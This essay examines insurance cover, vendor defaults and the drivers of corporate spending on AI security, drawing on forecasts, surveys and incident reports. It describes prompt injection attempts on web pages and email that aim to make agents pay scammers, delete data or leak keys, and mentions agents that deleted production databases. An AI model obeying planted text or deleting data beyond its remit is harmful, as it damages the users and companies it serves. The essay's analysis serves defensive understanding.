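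Whether an insurer pays for an AI agent's mistake may depend on how it happened. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. In one example, a cyber policy covers "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and the parties could dispute whether a prompt injection counts, because the attacker never logged in to anything. The agent read an email it was supposed to read and used its own permissions. Leung and colleagues classified the products mostly by what insurers say publicly, counting a risk as covered if the marketing named it. They treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit because the contracts may cover less.

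An agent's own mistake, such as the extra zero, is harder to insure. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* quotes Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla AI, as saying that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Armilla benefits from gaps in other insurers' policies, but the wording of ordinary cyber policies supports his point. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to PocketOS, whose agent deleted data with a valid token. The article also warns about sublimits, which cap particular kinds of claim, so a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

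Insurance cover for the clerk's leak could depend on who complains and why. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, written by a law firm for policyholders, says a claim over confidential data uploaded to an outside AI tool may fall under cyber, privacy or professional liability insurance. Each policy can have its own exclusions, so possibly none of them would cover the company's whole loss.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the US, introduced the most prominent AI exclusion, which is for generative AI in general liability insurance. It would probably make little difference in the invoice case, because it applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and a misdirected payment is none of these. Fenwick considers "absolute" AI exclusions in management liability policies more significant. Such an exclusion could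 matter if shareholders later sued the directors for letting an agent make payments without supervision.

Reuters found that cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reported on 3 December that exclusions denying cover to the victim of an autonomous AI attack were not yet widespread. The company whose agent carried out the attack is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy may cover its liability only if the policy includes "system failure" and the facts fit the definition.

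Reuters also reports that some insurers are discussing two exclusions. One would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. The other would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many companies at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. Leung and colleagues regard such simultaneous losses as the only truly new insurance problem in their study. For agents with the lethal trifecta, they recommend putting controls in place before buying coverage. The gateway and the spending limit are two such controls.

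### Whether the customer or the vendor should set the limits

Vendors argue that customers have to configure much of an agent's security themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users share responsibility for agent security, but it accepts that developers still have work to do on prompt injection. The vendors' argument is sound but incomplete. Microsoft cannot know which bank account belongs to a customer's supplier, or whether €48,000 is a normal sum for that customer. Microsoft also warns in its guidance that extra safeguards can slow an agent down and block legitimate actions, so a setting strict enough for a bank could make the same agent useless to a small design studio.

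Buyers argue that only vendors can close some security gaps, such as those behind EchoLeak, and that vendors leave some protections off by default, such as Microsoft's rule against Copilot using outside email. Customers can also misjudge the settings they do control, as PocketOS did when it created a token without knowing how much access the token gave.

The buyers have the better argument about defaults. Microsoft tells its customers to assume that injection will happen and to design for it, and vendors should follow the same advice when they choose default settings. An invoice agent could start with permission to read invoices and prepare payments, but be unable to send money until an administrator sets a spending limit. The customer would still choose the amount, but forgetting to set a limit would block payments instead of leaving them unlimited.

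Vendors have a commercial reason to resist restrictive defaults, because an agent that does little until someone configures it makes a poor first impression in a trial. A buyer can use the trial to test the defaults by leaving every setting unchanged, giving the agent a test invoice with an unfamiliar bank account, and seeing whether it pays.

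## Whether the incidents explain the spending

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that companies will spend about $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is an 83% increase, which implies spending of about $1.55 billion in 2025. The money pays for gateways, inventories and similar controls.

| Segment | Purpose | 2026 | Growth over 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
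| AI application security | Protects AI systems a company builds or runs | $508m | 82.1% | $851m |
| AI usage control | Controls employees' use of AI products | $433m | 86.6% | $749m |
| AI governance platforms | Keep inventories, policies and compliance records | $275m | 77.4% | $462m |
| AI gateways | Check traffic between AI systems, models and tools | $251m | 80.6% | $429m |
| Other | Not specified | $1,368m | 83.9% | $2,292m |
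| Total | | $2,835m | 83.0% | $4,783m |

Nearly half of the money is in the "other" row, which Gartner does not break down. The figures are also forecasts rather than a count of purchases.

### Why 0.1% is a misleading share

In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that total spending on AI would reach $2.59 trillion in 2026. Spending on securing AI would be about 0.1% of that, but the small share is weak evidence of neglect because the two totals cover very different purchases. Infrastructure such as servers, chips and devices makes up 55% of the $2.59 trillion, and technology companies building data centres buy most of that infrastructure. Gartner's John-David Lovelock wrote that ordinary enterprises "have yet to really flex their spending potential". A cloud company's need for filters against hostile email does not grow in proportion to the number of servers it buys.

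Spending on AI software and AI models is a closer comparison. Gartner expects the two to total $486 billion, and security spending is equal to 0.6% of that. It is almost 9% of the spending on models alone, which is $32.6 billion. Neither share is exact, since the software total probably includes many ordinary programs with AI features, but the choice of denominator clearly matters more than the widely quoted total in the trillions.

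The May forecast also includes $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity", 18 times the August figure for securing AI. Gartner does not define the category in its release, but it probably consists mostly of security products that use AI, such as phishing detection software, rather than products that protect AI.

These totals leave out some of the most useful controls. Nobody buys a security product when an engineer narrows a token's permissions or when Railway delays deletions for all its customers. The $2.8 billion therefore measures demand for a class of products, which is only part of the demand for governance.

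### Four explanations for the growth

In August, Gartner favoured incidents and demonstrated flaws as the explanation for the growth in spending. Its analyst Shailendra Upadhyay attributed the growth to companies' need to secure AI systems and deal with new vulnerabilities, and said attacks on open-source software had added to the problem. Companies can react to incidents without suffering a loss themselves. Kakao restricted OpenClaw after others had found its weaknesses, and a board that reads about PocketOS may ask what its own agents can delete.

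Six months earlier, Gartner had instead attributed the spending to regulation. Its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) predicts that AI regulation will cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. A law gives every company it covers a reason to spend, even those that have never had an incident, and that reason remains after news of an incident fades. Gartner's Lauren Kornutick said that regulators now expect audit-ready documentation, which governance platforms produce.

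The growth of AI use could explain the spending without any incident or law, because companies that run more agents have more to track and secure. Gartner expects spending on AI software to grow by 60% in 2026 and spending on AI models by 110%. If security spending grew from its 2025 level at the same rate as software spending, it would reach about $2.5 billion. At the rate for models, it would reach about $3.3 billion. Gartner's forecast of $2.8 billion is between the two. This is a rough test, because spending is a poor measure of use and Gartner may have derived its security forecast partly from its AI forecast. But it shows that greater use could account for nearly all of the increase.

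Vendors' marketing may also have created demand. Security companies pay for much of the research that finds flaws and many of the surveys that measure fear of them. They also support the bodies that rank the risks. F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, for example, became sponsors of OWASP's generative AI project in September. A commercial interest does not make a finding false. Aim Security had products to sell, and the EchoLeak attack it reported still worked. But if buyers' fear has grown much faster than the harm, marketing is a plausible cause.

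The four explanations overlap. Wider use of agents leads to both more incidents and more spending on security, so the two would rise together even if no buyer had ever heard of an incident. Incidents can also lead to laws, and vendors cite both the incidents and the laws in their advertising.

### Gartner's two figures for governance

In its February release, Gartner put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million. Its August figure for governance platforms in the same year was $275 million. Gartner does not explain the difference in either release.

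The growth rates suggest that Gartner was measuring different things in February and August, rather than lowering its estimate. It expected the February figure to pass $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year. In August it expected governance platforms to grow by 68% in 2027. A forecaster who had become more pessimistic about a market would not normally more than triple the growth rate it forecast. The February figure may include services or older compliance software, and the release uses "AI governance", "governance platforms" and "compliance spend" without distinguishing them.

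The August table provides a weak test of whether regulation is driving the spending. Governance platforms, the segment most closely tied to compliance, have the lowest growth rate in 2026, while usage control, which deals with shadow AI among other things, has the highest. But all the segments grow by between 77% and 87%, and a gap that small means little in a forecast. Such even growth could mean that wider use of AI is raising demand for everything at once, or that Gartner applied similar assumptions to every segment.

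### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Vendors and journalists use "incident" for demonstrations, attempts and losses. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works, as Aim did with EchoLeak. In an attempt, someone plants hostile text where a stranger's agent may read it. In a loss, an agent acts on such text or makes a mistake of its own, and someone is harmed. Demonstrations of prompt injection are common and attempts are increasing, but there are few confirmed losses.

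Google looked for prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. It first searched for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. The rest included jokes, promotion of the website's own business and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number were written to steal data, and others to delete the user's files. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

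The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also excludes most social media and all private email, and a search for known phrases misses attacks in unfamiliar wording.

Google's scan still helps to test OWASP's view that few injections are on record because companies work hard to prevent them. If OWASP is right, security spending is reducing the harm, and the small number of recorded incidents is not an argument against that spending. But Google counted hostile pages whether or not a defence later stopped them, so if skilled attackers had often tried and failed, the archive should have contained more of their work. Few skilled attackers were probably using the public web for injections in early 2026, although they may have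 preferred email.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from live websites. The company's *Fooling AI Agents* calls such attacks "actively weaponized", but the cases vary widely. In four, the attacker tried to make an agent pay for something or send its user to a payment page. Another promoted a site that impersonated a betting company. But one was an instruction on a spa's website to write only favourable reviews, and another was an instruction on a web page about accessibility to print "cabbage" five million times.

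Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent obeyed it. The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement with 24 injections meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a review system in use. The most common aim in its wider data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Palo Alto Networks sells products that block these pages and lists them in the article.

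Other finds look more like organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found prompt injections aimed at committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys. Zscaler, another security company, documented two campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them, which suggests that they expected to make money. These are still attempts, and nobody has shown how many agents paid.

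OWASP's quarterly round-ups are a poor basis for counting losses because OWASP selects the cases and does not try to be complete. Its round-up for early 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and the next quarter's has six cases, a mix of incidents and technical disclosures. An earlier edition (OWASP, 2025) included a scam that used an imitated voice against banks, which is a crime committed with AI rather than an attack on a company's AI.

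The same problem affects one of the most serious cases in the early-2026 round-up. Attackers broke into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. They used Claude and ChatGPT to look for weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them. They did not have to hijack an AI agent belonging to the government, so an agent registry or a filter for hostile prompts would have done little to prevent the breach.

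The best-documented losses of 2026 had causes other than prompt injection. PocketOS's agent had too much access, and LiteLLM's users installed tampered software. At Binance, the attackers relied on malware and stolen credentials, and the role of an AI tool remains unclear. If companies were responding only to these losses, they would have more reason to restrict permissions and pin software versions than to buy injection filters.

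### What the surveys asked

Surveys could in principle establish why companies buy these products, but the most widely quoted ones measured something else. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents said that the risk from AI vulnerabilities had increased over the previous year. This result is the source of the claim that 87% consider AI vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. Respondents were asked whether each of seven cyber risks had "increased, decreased or stayed the same", and 77% also reported an increase in fraud and phishing. They did not compare how fast the risks were growing, so the highest percentage does not necessarily identify the fastest-growing risk.

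The figure changed further as others repeated it. The World Economic Forum's press release, *New Report*, states that the 87% had "experienced rising AI-related vulnerabilities", although the question asked for their opinion. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, wrote that the vulnerabilities included prompt injection, which the question did not mention. She also credited OWASP with finding prompt injection in 73% of audited AI deployments, but did not name the document. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training.

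The survey is fairly broad. The World Economic Forum collected answers between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. Accenture, which sells security consulting, collaborated on the report.

A second survey question bears more directly on motives for spending. According to the World Economic Forum, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their biggest security concern about generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The share naming attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. This shift is consistent with companies connecting AI to their own files during that period. But regulation was not among the possible answers, so the question cannot show that it matters less.

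Security chiefs were also less worried about AI than their bosses. Chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks to their organisations, while the security chiefs' top three were ransomware, supply chain disruption and flaws in ordinary software. Chief executives may know more about their companies' plans for AI, or they may be more exposed to headlines and sales pitches, which would fit the marketing explanation.

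Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* reports that 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern and 16% named regulatory compliance. Google, which sells cloud services, commissioned the survey. A company's top security concern also isn't necessarily its reason for buying governance products. A bank may worry most about leaks but buy a governance platform because its regulator expects records.

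The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* says companies set up governance programmes because of laws and standards, along with social and technical pressures. The IAPP partnered on the report with Credo AI, which sells a governance platform. Part of the disagreement may come from whom each survey asked, since security staff deal with leaks and privacy staff deal with laws.

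The IAPP's data also support the view that wider use of AI explains the spending. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, rising to over 85% among those that used AI. Some organisations without AI must therefore have been working on governance too, perhaps because they were preparing to adopt AI or expected new rules.

Other surveys asked companies whether they had suffered an AI incident. In one by Kroll, which sells security services, 76% had suffered one within two years, and 27% put the cost above $1 million. RegTech Analyst's *Why AI governance is now a top security priority* repeats a claim by the vendor Theta Lake that 75% of security chiefs had experienced or suspected one, then cites Samsung's leaks from 2023. In a Kiteworks survey covered in Smart Industry's *Survey*, almost two-thirds of companies that had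 deployed AI reported an AI-related incident, while 74% of all respondents had suffered a general security incident. AI incidents can be nearly as common as all others only if the definition is very wide, perhaps wide enough to include one employee pasting a document into a chatbot.

Kroll's results also suggest that an incident may not lead directly to a purchase. Nine in ten respondents named barriers to spending more on AI security, such as an unclear return and executives who did not understand the risks. Since 76% had suffered an incident, at least 66% must have reported both an incident and a barrier.

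### What the dates show

If incidents caused the spending, it should have risen after them. Some companies did change their practices soon after an incident. Samsung banned chatbots within two months of its leaks, Replit separated development from production databases after its agent deleted Lemkin's, and Railway extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS loss. Each change addressed what had gone wrong, and the company itself connected it to the incident, but none of the changes required a customer to buy a security product.

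The evidence is much weaker for acquisitions, because they show that a buyer expects demand but not where the demand comes from. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, three months after Aim disclosed EchoLeak. The publicity may have made Aim more attractive, but negotiations often take months, and Cato may have wanted an AI security team anyway. In August 2026, Gartner predicted that larger security companies would buy more startups as the market grew. It described this as ordinary consolidation and did not mention any incident.

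Product launches can be even more misleading. Microsoft made Agent 365 generally available on 1 May 2026, a week after PocketOS lost its database, but such a product takes longer than a week to build. The rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot is more likely to be a response to an incident, because it closes the route EchoLeak used. But Microsoft added it thirteen months after EchoLeak was disclosed, and by then had many other reasons to do so.

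Some protections also came before the best-known incidents. Amazon's warning to its engineers and OpenAI's new API terms both preceded Samsung's leaks, so they cannot have been responses to those leaks, though they may have been responses to the same risk.

The share of organisations that check the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's survey to 64% in the 2026 edition. This is the best dated evidence of buyers' behaviour. All the responses were in by 1 October 2025, so the OpenClaw, LiteLLM, PocketOS and Binance incidents played no part in the rise. EchoLeak, the Amazon Q attack and the deletion at SaaStr became public a few months before the survey and could have contributed, as could the spread of AI during the same year. The survey did not cover why companies had started checking.

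Dates are less useful for judging regulation's effect on spending, because companies know about laws in advance and may buy long before a deadline. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place few direct duties on ordinary buyers, and GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026, after Gartner had made its forecast. These three rules therefore explain little of the year's spending directly. Older European duties and the expectation of more laws could explain much more.

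On this evidence, the growth of AI use best explains how much companies spend, because it matches the pace of the increase and requires no assumption about what buyers have read or feared. Incidents and demonstrations better explain which controls they ask for. A company that had only heard that AI was spreading might buy an inventory, but it would have little reason to keep outside email away from its assistant or to delay deletions. The effects of regulation and marketing are harder to estimate. A convincing test would compare purchases by companies with similar AI use but different legal obligations, such as European banks under DORA and retailers outside it, before and after a well-known incident. No such comparison appears to be public.
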